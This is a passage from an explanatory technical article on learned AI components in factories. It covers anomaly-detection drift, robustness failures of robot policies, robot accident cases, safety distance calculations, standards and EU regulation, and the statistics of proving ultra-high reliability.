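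*Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) isolates the effect of the background by replacing only what lay behind the objects in MVTec AD and leaving the defects unchanged. Popular detectors lost between 1.7 and 16 points. The effect of changing the product is harder to isolate, because a new product also brings new defects. *Kaputt* (Hofer, 2025) tested detectors on an extreme case, retail goods that vary greatly in shape and position, and none exceeded an AUROC of 57%, not much better than guessing.

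### Correcting for new conditions with eight good parts

A factory that changes its lamps can photograph a few hundred good parts again and rebuild the memory bank. SPARC, which Han and colleagues published in August 2026, needs at most eight pictures of parts confirmed to be good. It corrects the features before the detector compares them, without retraining the network.

In the two-number example, suppose two good parts under the new lamp give (7, 1) and (9, 1) at the same spot. They differ only in brightness, so SPARC treats brightness at that spot as a nuisance and replaces it with the average, 8, in both the stored and new features. The stored (2, 1) and the good part at (9, 1) both become (8, 1), so the part's score returns to 0. A scratch at (9, 4) becomes (8, 4) and scores 3, as it did under the old lamp.

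Real features have many more numbers, and SPARC finds a separate set of nuisance directions for each cell of the grid. If $f$ is a feature in one cell, $\mu$ is the average of the good parts there, and the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the differences between those parts, the corrected feature is

$$f_{\text{corr}}=f-VV^{\top}(f-\mu)$$

This projection removes all variation along those directions and leaves the rest unchanged. Eight pictures can differ from their average in at most seven independent directions, so most of the feature remains.

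The example also shows how SPARC can fail. If both good parts had given (9, 1), there would have been no difference between them for SPARC to remove, even though the lamp had raised the brightness by 7. If a stain shows up only as a change in brightness, SPARC removes it along with the lamp's effect. The part must also appear in the same place in every picture, so that each cell always covers the same area of the part.

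Han and colleagues tested SPARC with seven detectors whose overall scores depend on the corrected features. Across MVTec AD 2 and AeBAD-S, it raised image AUROC by an average of 13.8 points and AU-PRO by 3.5. PatchCore's AUROC rose from 68.7% to 83.6% on MVTec AD 2, but it still scored the normal image as more anomalous in about one in six pairs of normal and defective images. On the engine blades in AeBAD-S, its AUROC rose only from 64.1% to 66.3%, starting below the 71.0% quoted earlier because the test procedure was different. On two benchmarks without a deliberate shift, the average change in AUROC ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 1.8, depending on the detector, so a factory has little reason to leave the correction on when conditions have not changed.

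The eight pictures came from the same pool as the test images, so the detector could be tested on a different picture of a part used to calibrate it. When the researchers removed all such pictures, the gains in AUROC were smaller but still positive for most detectors. The average gain in AUROC also stayed positive when up to three of the eight parts were defective, although fewer were enough to worsen the marking of defects.

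### Competition entries from 2025 and 2026

VAND, an annual competition in visual anomaly detection, has used MVTec AD 2 since 2025. It scores entries by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pixels that are really defective) with recall (the share of defective pixels that the detector flags):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

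Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on a threshold, so a detector that ranks parts well can still score poorly if its threshold is badly set. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 winner, ISVL, scored 53.8% in regular light and 51.4% in mixed light. PatchCore fell only from 3.7% to 3.4%, but its score was already near zero in regular light.

The 2025 entrants could use a different design or different settings for each product. The 2026 rules required a single configuration for all eight products, which is closer to what a factory with many product variants needs. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that, like PatchCore, stores features of good parts in a memory bank. The team extracted these features with a much larger pretrained network, of about 840 million parameters, and randomly brightened or darkened the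 training images by up to 20%. The table gives F1 in regular light, then in mixed light.

| Product | ISVL (2025) | RoBiS (2025) | SuperADD (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric | 85.0 / 81.8 | 87.5 / 73.4 | 88.5 / 86.1 |
| Vial | 44.0 / 42.1 | 48.7 / 48.8 | 64.4 / 63.5 |
| Sheet metal | 69.7 / 69.7 | 71.0 / 70.9 | 55.7 / 55.5 |
| Wall plugs | 12.0 / 6.2 | 14.4 / 3.4 | 26.4 / 18.4 |
| Can | 17.0 / 9.2 | 1.9 / 0.8 | 11.6 / 0.4 |
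| Average of all eight | 53.8 / 51.4 | 51.0 / 46.5 | 57.4 / 54.4 |

SuperADD has the best average score and loses only 3 points in mixed light, so larger pretrained networks and varied training images do help. But the average isn't useful to a factory that makes cans, because on cans the score falls from 11.6% to 0.4%. Roming and colleagues note that some of the defects on the cans are barely visible to the eye.

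SuperADD also chooses its threshold more realistically than SuperAD, the 2025 entry it builds on. SuperAD used test images with known defects, which a new production line would not have. Roming and colleagues instead set aside an eighth of the training images of good parts, take the 95th percentile of their anomaly scores, and multiply it by a fixed factor of about 1.3 to 1.5. This works as long as good parts keep scoring as they did in the set-aside images.

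### Why the production line may notice nothing

If a batch of 100,000 parts contains 100 defective ones, a station that detects 98% of them lets 2 through. If detection falls to 70%, 30 get through, fifteen times as many.

The total number of rejected parts barely changes when detection falls. If the station also rejects 2.3% of the good parts, it rejects about 2,270 good parts and 98 defective ones before the fall, and about 2,270 good parts and 70 defective ones after it. The number of good parts rejected varies by about 47 (one standard deviation) from batch to batch by chance alone, so a drop of 28 is too small to stand out.

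More often, a lighting change first raises scores, so the station starts rejecting good parts. Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues name false rejects as the likely result of ageing lamps. People notice false rejects quickly, but their response may let defects through. Suppose good parts score 10 on average and defective ones 14, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A threshold of 12 rejects 2.3% of good parts and 97.7% of defective ones. New lamps then raise the averages to 13 and 15.5. The station now rejects 84% of good parts, so an engineer raises the threshold to 15. False rejects return to 2.3% and production looks normal again, but the station detects only 69% of defects.

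Checking accepted parts by hand is a slow way to discover this. With 30 defects among roughly 97,700 accepted parts, an inspector who examines 1,000 of them has a 74% chance of finding no defect. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the inspector would need to examine nearly 10,000. It is much quicker to send 20 parts with known defects through the station at the start of each shift. If the station detects only 70% of defects, it has less than a one in a thousand chance of catching all 20. But this test covers only the kinds of defect in the set.

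Keeping detection at 98% can also be too expensive, because the detector may reject most of the good parts. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Valeo and at Intel measured how many good parts a detector accepts when its threshold lets 2% of defective parts through. On images of a real product with more than 20 kinds of defect, PatchCore had a respectable AUROC of 88.0%, but at that threshold it accepted only 16.5% of the good parts. None of the eight detectors they tested accepted more than 28%. A factory using such a detector must either send most of its output to human inspectors or let more defects through.

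### Drift in machine monitoring and process control

A network can also be trained on the sound or vibration of a healthy gearbox to raise an alarm when it changes, so that technicians can replace a bearing before it breaks. But a healthy machine's sound and vibration can change too, for example with its speed. In a typical nine-ball bearing, the balls strike a flaw in the outer ring about 3.6 times per turn of the shaft, or 108 times a second at 1,800 revolutions per minute. At 1,500 revolutions per minute, they strike it 90 times a second, and the frequencies of all the healthy sounds tied to the rotation change as well. A network trained at one speed may raise a false alarm at the other or fail to recognise the flaw.

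DCASE, an annual machine-listening competition, provides a public test of this problem with recordings of machines such as fans, gearboxes and valves. In 2025, entrants tried to build detectors that keep working when the background noise or other conditions change. They trained the detectors on noisy recordings of machines running normally, plus a few clips of either factory noise alone or the machine alone. The extra clips can help a detector learn which sounds come from the machine.

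Regular retraining to correct for drift can hide faults in condition monitoring, because the fault itself is often a slow drift. Suppose a worn bearing vibrates 1% more each week, and the monitor raises an alarm at 20% above normal. If "normal" is the level when the bearing was new, the alarm comes after 19 weeks. If the monitor keeps updating "normal" to the average of the previous four weeks, the alarm never comes, because the current level is never more than about 2.5% above that average.

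In process control, as with TaxiNet, the model's output affects its next input. For example, a learned model might estimate how far a resin has cured in an oven from the temperature and conveyor speed, while a controller adjusts the heat to keep that estimate on target. If a new supplier's resin cures more slowly, the same readings now correspond to a less complete cure, which is concept shift. The controller still keeps the estimate on target, but the parts leave the oven under-cured. A conventional controller fails in the same way if its thermometer reads too high. In both cases, the control-room record shows the process on target, and only a separate measurement of the oven or the product reveals the error.

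Researchers often test process monitors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that engineers at Eastman published in 1993. One of its standard faults is a slow drift in reaction speed. Researchers can use the simulation to check whether a monitor detects a known drift, but not to measure how often real plants drift in ways the simulation doesn't include.

### When a missed defect becomes a safety failure

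Most missed defects only cost money. Even in aerospace, inspection is not a safety function, because any danger from a missed defect comes later, perhaps after thousands of flights.

The danger of a missed crack depends on the part. Regulators require an engine's casing to contain a single broken fan or turbine blade, so a missed crack in a blade like those in AeBAD-S should normally mean losing an engine rather than an aircraft. A disc, which holds the blades, bursts with too much energy for any practical casing to stop the fragments.

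Later inspections reduce the danger. If a second inspection finds 90% of whatever the first one missed, the 30 escapes in the earlier example become 3, and a third equally good inspection leaves an average of 0.3. The reduction is smaller if the inspections tend to miss the same defects. A camera and a fluorescent dye, for example, both reveal only defects that reach the surface, so neither will find a pore deep in the metal, though ultrasound or X-rays might.

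Engineers also use detection rates to decide when to inspect again. They assume that a new part may already contain a crack just small enough to be missed, calculate how fast it would grow, and schedule the next inspection before the crack becomes dangerous. For the starting size, they often use one that inspectors found at least 90% of the time in trials. If an automated station replaces the inspectors and a change of light lowers its detection rate for cracks of that size to 70%, it will miss larger cracks than the schedule allows for.

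The crash of United Airlines Flight 232 in 1989, which involved no machine learning, shows that a defect can pass several inspections. The fan disc in the DC-10's tail engine burst over Iowa, disabling all three hydraulic systems, and 112 people died. The crack had started at a flaw in the titanium that the manufacturer's inspections had missed almost two decades earlier. The NTSB concluded that the airline's inspectors had later failed to detect the crack, and blamed inadequate attention to human limitations in the inspection process.

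## Learned robots and the safety functions that protect workers

An error by an inspection network can pass a bad part or scrap a good one, but an error by a network that steers a robot arm can move the arm into a person. About five million robots now work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). Most repeat paths that people programmed. Robots driven by learned components are newer, and nearly all published measurements of how they fail come from simulators and laboratories.

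### From a stored path to a learned policy

A technician typically programs a conventional robot by guiding the arm through a series of points, and the controller stores the joint angles and replays them. A welding robot returns to the same points all day, whether or not a car door is in front of it. A sensor may start the cycle or select one of several stored paths, but the technician can still list beforehand every place the arm will go.

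A learned policy is a network that computes each small movement from camera images and joint positions, usually many times a second, instead of following a stored path. In a vision-language-action model (VLA), the input also includes an instruction in words, such as "put the bowl on the plate". Developers usually start with a network pretrained on pictures and text, then train it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. A related design, the world-action model, also learns from video how a scene changes as the robot moves.

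Learned control is attractive because the arm can reach for a part that lies somewhere new, but nobody can list beforehand where the arm will go. Each movement also changes the next camera image, so small errors can build up, as they did in TaxiNet. *RobustVLA* (2025) traces large failures late in a task to minor deviations such as a badly calibrated motor or a delayed command.

### What a moved camera does

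*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies by changing one condition at a time in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks in which an arm picks up and places everyday objects. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) later tested six newer policies on the same altered tasks. The table gives the average success rate across the policies in each study.

| Condition | Ten policies, 2025 | Six policies, 2026 |
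|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.6% | 97.4% |
| Lighting changed | 61.0% | 95.4% |
| Instruction reworded | 65.3% | 84.3% |
| Objects added or moved | 60.9% | 80.0% |
| Arm starts in a different pose | 30.5% | 60.4% |
| Camera moved | 28.5% | 58.3% |

The newer policies do much better. Their scores fall by only 2 points when the lighting changes, but they still fall by 39 points when the camera is moved. A person looking at the pictures would expect the opposite, because a scene is easier to recognise from a slightly different angle than in deep shadow.

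The reason is probably geometric. A policy learns to convert positions in the image into movements of the arm, and turning the camera shifts those positions, whereas dimming the light does not. If someone knocks the camera bracket and turns the camera by 5 degrees, an object 80 centimetres away appears 7 centimetres to one side of its true position. A policy that depends on the old view will then close the gripper 7 centimetres from the part.

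A second camera on the robot's wrist helps, because it moves with the gripper and keeps the same view of it. Fei and colleagues tested two versions of one policy, with and without a wrist camera. After the outside camera moved, the version with a wrist camera succeeded in 59.7% of tasks and the other in 16.8%. When they blacked out the outside camera, three policies with wrist cameras still completed between 43% and 67% of tasks.

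A robot policy's success rate on unchanged tasks is a poor guide to how well it performs when conditions change. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 97.9% of unchanged tasks but only 38.4% of those in which the arm started in a different pose. A rival policy, π0.5, succeeded in 96.5% and 75.1% respectively. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost 1.6 percentage points when the lighting changed, 21.3 when the layout changed and 78.8 when the camera moved, which reduced its success rate to 9.8%.

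### Shortcuts in position and wording

Among the layout changes that Fei and colleagues tested, adding extra objects to the table made little difference to five of the ten policies, but moving the target object lowered success sharply. This suggests that the policies had learned to rely partly on the object's usual position. A factory fixture that holds every part in the same spot would hide this shortcut until somebody changed the fixture.

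Another shortcut was to infer the task from the scene instead of the instruction. When the researchers deleted the instruction, one policy did about as well as before on a group of tasks in which the arm picks up a named object. When they kept the scene but asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object. An operator therefore can't count on a typed or spoken "stop" in place of an emergency stop button.

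Newer policies depend more on the instructions they are given, but they are also sensitive to the exact wording. Wang and colleagues tested the six policies on a separate set of paraphrased instructions, which none had seen in training, and measured success rates from 51% to 82%. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports lower performance after changes as small as replacing "pick" with "grab".

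### Evidence from real robots

The camera problem also occurs on real robot arms. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), researchers trained policies on images from several camera positions and tested them from new ones. In a headphone-stand task that requires the gripper to line up precisely with the headphones, the ordinary policy succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts, while a policy trained to produce the same action from every view succeeded in 14. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 7–34% and 30–64%. The improved policy succeeded in all 30 attempts at a task with a laptop lid, a larger object that needs less precise alignment.

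These results are weak evidence of how often a learned policy fails in production. Despite its name, *IndustrialVLA-Bench* contains no factory tasks, and Wang and colleagues warn against using its scores to justify unsupervised deployment. Carmakers are preparing to introduce humanoid robots, but The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) reports that experts doubt the promised gains in efficiency. Published success rates from working production lines would settle much of that disagreement, but they are hard to find.

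A factory can avoid many of the large drops in success rate by bolting down its cameras and checking them at the start of each shift. However, the success rate doesn't measure danger, because the benchmarks record only whether the arm completed the task. An arm that stops short of a bowl counts the same as one that swings through the place where a worker's head might be.

### Who gets hurt, and how

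*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 in severe injury reports held by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, which resulted in 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which resulted in 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

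South Korea has one of the highest densities of industrial robots in the world. The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reports 355 casualties there from 2011 to 2020, including 29 deaths. The robot caught or pinched the worker in just over half the cases and struck them in about a third. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. One source may have mislabelled the number 355, since it refers to all casualties in the first and to manufacturing accidents in the second. Neither total separates learned robots from programmed ones.

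The newspaper's headline refers to the best-known of these deaths. On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets at a packing plant in Goseong seized a man in his forties and pressed him against a conveyor belt. He died of head and chest injuries. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check whether this one was working properly.

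The newspaper reported the next day that police believed the sensor had recognised the man as a box. A day later, police gave a different account to the Associated Press, whose report The Star published as *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023). The head of investigations at the local station said the robot was not an advanced one powered by artificial intelligence. Another officer said security video showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered it, and that it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box".

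On this account, no learned component was involved. The sensor responded to a box, or to something in the place where boxes arrive, and the arm ran its programmed cycle with a man in the way. The police were still looking for defects in the machine, so this early statement did not establish the cause. The first version still appears in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm linked to AI, which lists the death as Incident 599 and describes a robot that reportedly could not tell the man from the boxes of produce.

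A more useful question is why the robot could move while he was within reach. The reports do not describe the fence or say whether anyone had tried to isolate the power. A similar death in Western Australia is better documented. WorkSafe WA's *Worker fatally injured by a robot palletiser* (2013) explains that a machine operator at a fertiliser factory entered the fenced area while the robot still had power and accidentally set off a light sensor, and the arm trapped him against steel rollers. Someone had added a gate to the fence after the robot went into service, and a gap there let people squeeze through without tripping any safety device.

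### Cases from 2025 and 2026

More recent accidents follow the same pattern. In January 2025, a robotic arm at a food-packaging manufacturer in Queensland restarted, knocked a worker over and pressed down on them, breaking three ribs. The company pleaded guilty, and the prosecutor's summary mentions a lack of isolation (Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor, 2026). In June 2025, an agency worker on a Japanese welding line leaned in between a transfer robot and a welding jig to check the equipment while the line was running. The robot crushed the worker, who died the following January, according to Shizuoka Labour Bureau's list of workplace deaths, *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026).

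Neither summary mentions a learned component. Both accidents happened to people close to a machine that could still move. The standard precaution is for each person who enters to cut the power and lock the switch with their own padlock. This works equally well for programmed and learned robots, but it matters more for learned ones, because an experienced technician can anticipate a stored path but not the movements of a policy that reacts to whatever the camera sees, including the technician.

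An engineer in China narrowly escaped serious injury when a humanoid robot made by Unitree kicked out during a test, according to iefimerida's *Ρομπότ εκτός ελέγχου ρίχνει κλωτσιές σε μηχανικό σε δοκιμαστική λειτουργία* (2026). Many humanoids use learned controllers to walk and balance, so a learned controller could plausibly have caused the kick. But a loose cable or a wrong command from the test software could also have caused it, and a news report isn't enough to tell which did.

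### Protection that does not depend on the policy

Engineers can limit the effects of a bad command even when nobody can guarantee what a policy will command. They usually put the safety function in separate equipment. A laser scanner measures the distance to anything nearby, sensors in the joints measure the arm's actual speed, and a safety controller slows the arm or removes its drive power when a limit is reached. The policy runs on another computer and cannot override the safety controller. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) lists this use of conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment as one of its three subjects.

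According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, robots that share space with people rely mainly on two safety functions. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot before anyone can reach it. Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people but keeps the contact too gentle to injure them. A third form of collaboration, hand-guided control, lets a person move the arm directly.

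For separation monitoring, the designer has to calculate how far away a person must be when the stop begins. Both the person and the robot keep moving while the system reacts, and the person keeps walking while the robot brakes. The minimum distance is

$$S=v_h\,(t_r+t_s)+v_r\,t_r+b+a$$

where $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person, $t_r$ is the reaction time of the scanner and controller, $t_s$ is the time the robot takes to stop, $b$ is the distance it covers while braking, and $a$ is an allowance for measurement errors and for an arm stretched out ahead of the body. Take a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a robot moving at 1.0 metre per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.4 seconds, 0.2 metres of braking and 0.2 metres of allowances:

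$$S=1.6\times0.5+1.0\times0.1+0.2+0.2=1.3\ \text{metres}$$

The person's walking accounts for more than half of this distance. If the robot moves at a quarter of the speed and brakes equally hard, it stops in 0.1 seconds, and the distance shrinks to about 0.56 metres. This is why many cells have an outer zone that slows the robot and an inner zone that stops it.

Delay in detecting the person increases the required separation distance because the person and the robot both keep moving in the meantime. A system that needs another 0.3 seconds to process its images adds $(1.6+1.0)\times0.3=0.78$ metres, which raises the distance from 1.30 to 2.08 metres. A circle with the larger radius covers about two and a half times as much floor.

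The calculation uses no information about the policy. It assumes that the robot is heading straight for the person at its measured speed. A command could create a greater danger only by making the robot accelerate, which a speed limit in the safety controller prevents. An erratic policy therefore slows production by causing extra stops, but the person remains protected as long as the scanner can detect them, nobody runs, and a stopped robot is harmless.

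### When a stopped robot is still dangerous

A humanoid that loses power falls over. Treat one that is 1.7 metres tall and weighs 60 kilograms as a uniform rod pivoting at its feet. As it hits the floor, its top is moving at

$$v=\sqrt{3gL}=\sqrt{3\times9.8\times1.7}\approx7\ \text{metres per second}$$

and the fall has released about 500 joules. By comparison, an arm with 10 kilograms of moving mass carries 5 joules at 1 metre per second. Cutting the power, which makes a bolted-down arm safe, here starts the accident. People would have to stay at least the robot's own height away from it even after it had stopped walking.

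The robot could instead kneel or sit before its motors switch off, but its motors, balance sensors and controller would all have to keep working for a second or more, much as an aircraft needs some working system to reach a runway. If the controller is learned, the safe stop depends on the kind of component that the safety function was meant to guard against. A wheeled base with a low centre of gravity avoids the problem but cannot handle stairs or narrow gaps. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics has designed its new humanoid to work close to people. Its safety will depend largely on what happens when it loses power or balance next to someone.

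The load can be as dangerous as the robot. Power and force limiting protects workers only when contact is blunt. A push of 100 newtons spread over a square centimetre of padding is uncomfortable, but the same push through a blade tip of one square millimetre produces a hundred times the pressure. Stopping the robot doesn't always help either, because a dropped load keeps moving. If a gripper moving at 1 metre per second loses a casting one metre above the floor, the casting travels about 0.45 metres before it lands, more than twice the braking distance in the example above, and molten metal or acid would splash further.

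The engineer who assesses the risks of a programmed robot knows what it will carry. But a robot with a learned policy that follows instructions in words may pick up anything on the bench, including a knife, and a force limit that is safe when it carries a cardboard box is unsafe when it carries a knife. To prevent injuries, the factory can keep sharp objects out of reach, fit a gripper too narrow to hold them, or put the robot behind a fence whenever the load is hazardous.

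### A guard that is itself learned

A laser scanner can't distinguish a person from a pallet, so it stops the robot for both. A trained camera system could distinguish them, which would prevent many unnecessary stops. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* is one example of research on this approach.

How reliable such a detector must be depends on what it is allowed to do. Suppose it can only slow the robot down, for example when someone appears at the far side of the room, while the scanner still controls the final stop. If the detector misses the person, the scanner still stops the robot, and a false alarm only slows the robot for a few seconds. The detector is therefore not a safety function. Now suppose the detector can make the scanner ignore an approaching object that it classifies as a pallet. A person misclassified as a pallet then has no protection, so the detector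 has become a safety function and needs the corresponding level of reliability.

If a detector misses one person in 1,000, and ten people approach the robot each hour, it fails dangerously about once every 100 hours. Performance level d, common for robot safety functions, allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, a limit 10,000 times lower. The comparison is rough because that limit covers only hardware faults, and because the detector examines many images of each approach. But those images resemble one another, so a detector that misses a crouching worker in grey overalls against a grey wall may keep missing them until they reach the arm.

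### Standards

The main robot safety standard is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the surrounding cell and application. ISO (2025) published the current edition of Part 2 in February 2025. It now includes the requirements for collaborative robots that were previously in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. The new edition of Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, whereas the 2011 edition required only a few, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. IBF Solutions explains that Part 1 also introduces two classes of robot. Class 1 robots are too weak to pose a significant hazard, and their safety controls usually need to reach only performance level b. Most industrial robots are class 2 and must meet the usual, higher requirements.

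Both parts now address cybersecurity where it affects safety. This matters for learned robots because a policy usually runs on a networked computer that receives frequent software updates. A separate safety controller protects people only as long as nobody can change its limits through that network.

Engineers have guidance but no finished standard for using learned components inside a safety function. TR 5469, published in January 2024, covers this use, conventional guards around AI, and the use of AI to design safety functions. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are replacing it with a technical specification, TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, TS 22440 covers the same three subjects and adds detail on machine learning and on security threats that could affect safety. The part of TS 22440 containing worked examples was still a committee draft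 when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

### European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces an older directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to its corrected text. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" before they are sold, even if the manufacturer has followed every relevant standard. A machine with such a component built in must also be assessed, but only for that component.

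This rule doesn't cover a learned policy that moves an arm, as long as a conventional safety function protects people from the arm. A learned person detector that decides whether the arm stops is the clearest candidate for coverage. But the word "self-evolving" is ambiguous. A network that learns on the factory floor clearly evolves, but a manufacturer could argue that the rule doesn't cover one locked before sale. Excluding locked networks would be odd, since the errors described so far in them came from training that had already finished.

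The EU AI Act originally added a second set of duties. It treats an AI safety component as high-risk when the product it belongs to needs independent assessment under a law listed in the Act's Annex I. Machinery was in Section A of that annex, where the Act's detailed requirements apply directly. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and came into force three days later (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

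The amendment moved machinery to Section B, which already contained civil aviation. Any AI requirements for products in Section B come through the sector's own law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* says the official reason for the move is that applying both the AI Act and machinery law to one machine might lead to overlaps. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that a manufacturer should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

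According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the same law delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties by 12 months, to August 2028, for products under Annex I and by 16 months, to December 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III. The Annex I date matters much less to robot makers now that machinery has moved. The Annex III date can still affect a factory, because that annex includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers, and a camera installed to keep people away from a robot could also record how quickly they work.

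Manufacturers usually show that they comply with EU product law by following harmonised standards, which the EU has formally recognised for that purpose. In May 2026, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised that, until such standards exist for the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to limit their liability, on the state of science. Manufacturers of conventional scanners can draw on decades of practice, while those whose scanners use machine learning have a 2024 technical report and the drafts of its successor.

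## What testing can and cannot show about rare failures

The most direct way to find out how often a learned component fails is to run it for a long time and count the failures. This is feasible for many factory uses but not for aviation's strictest limit, about one failure in a billion flight hours. A component has to meet that limit if its wrong output alone could destroy an airliner. To support the limit, a test would have to run the component for about 3 billion hours without a failure. Nobody can run a test that long in realistic conditions, so testing alone cannot show that the component meets the limit.

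### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a component fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and one failure does not make another more likely. The chance that it runs for $t$ hours without failing is

$$P(\text{no failure in }t)=e^{-\lambda t}$$

A component that fails too often should rarely pass the test. If "rarely" means at most 5% of the time, which corresponds to 95% confidence, the test must last

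$$t=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}$$

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night accumulates 8.76 million hours a year, so it would need about 340 years to reach 3 billion hours. A test that allows for one failure needs about 4.7 billion hours.

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 machines running without pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
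| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | 340 years |

The second and third rows are the upper limits for machinery's performance levels d and e. Those limits formally cover only hardware faults, but they show how much easier the factory's problem is. A supplier with 1,000 identical person detectors in service could check the level d figure in about four months if someone recorded every person they missed. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

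In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the classic statement of the problem, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a shortcut for estimating reliability, which is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for a flight control system after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

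Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe about a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without a failure. The observer should give it a probability of $t_0/(t_0+t)$ of surviving another $t$ hours, which is one half when $t = t_0$. The observer would therefore have to watch a billion failure-free hours before giving the system an even chance of surviving a billion more.

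Correcting a fault also weakens the evidence from earlier hours of testing, because the correction may introduce a new fault. This is a particular problem for learned components, because retraining can change every weight in the network. In conventional code, a programmer who changes one line can often show that the rest of the program behaves as before.

### What a held-out test set guarantees

Developers of learned components usually count images instead of hours. They set aside labelled images that played no part in training and measure the share $\hat R$ that the model gets wrong. If the $n$ images are independent draws from one distribution, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this share is likely to be from the true error rate $R$:

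$$P\big(|\hat R-R|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

About 1.84 million images are therefore enough to estimate the error rate to within 0.001, whatever the true rate is. If the model makes no errors in the test, 3,000 images are enough to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.1%, by the same arithmetic as for hours.

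An error rate of 0.1% is far above aviation targets. At that rate, a camera system that processes ten images a second would get 36 of its 36,000 images wrong every hour. Other software can often filter out a single bad frame, but not an error that lasts several seconds.

The guarantee applies only to images that had no influence on the model. Training selects one network from an enormous number, and that network may fit the training images partly by luck. A simple generalisation bound allows for this by requiring the inequality to hold for every network that training could have selected. A network with a million 32-bit weights has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible versions, so the same accuracy would take about 11 trillion training images. Researchers have found tighter bounds, but testing on fresh images is much simpler. Those images become less useful each time developers use them to choose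 between models. Picking the best of 100 finished models on one test set raises the requirement from 1.84 million images to about 4.1 million.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. At 30 frames a second, 17 hours of video contain 1.84 million frames, but successive frames show the same runway under the same sun. If the network misplaces a corner in one frame, it will probably misplace it in the next. Let $m$ be the number of frames in each approach and $\rho$ the correlation between errors on two frames of the same approach. The video is then worth only

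$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent images. With two-minute approaches of 3,600 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, the 17 hours are worth about 1,000 images, or two per approach. Even this assumes that the approaches are independent of one another, which is doubtful if they were all at one airport in one week. Developers should also keep all the frames of an approach together when they divide their data. Otherwise the test set will contain near-copies of training images.

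A component that steers can do well on even a large and varied test set and still fail when it is in control. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone policy that learned to imitate an expert controller from about 5.5 million frames. On held-out frames from the expert's flights, its typical error in the commanded velocity was 0.02 metres per second. When it flew by itself in a simulator, it completed none of 60 missions. The expert's velocity changes so little from one moment to the next that repeating the recent value is nearly always right in the recordings, but a policy that does this in flight never corrects its drift.

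### When operation differs from the test

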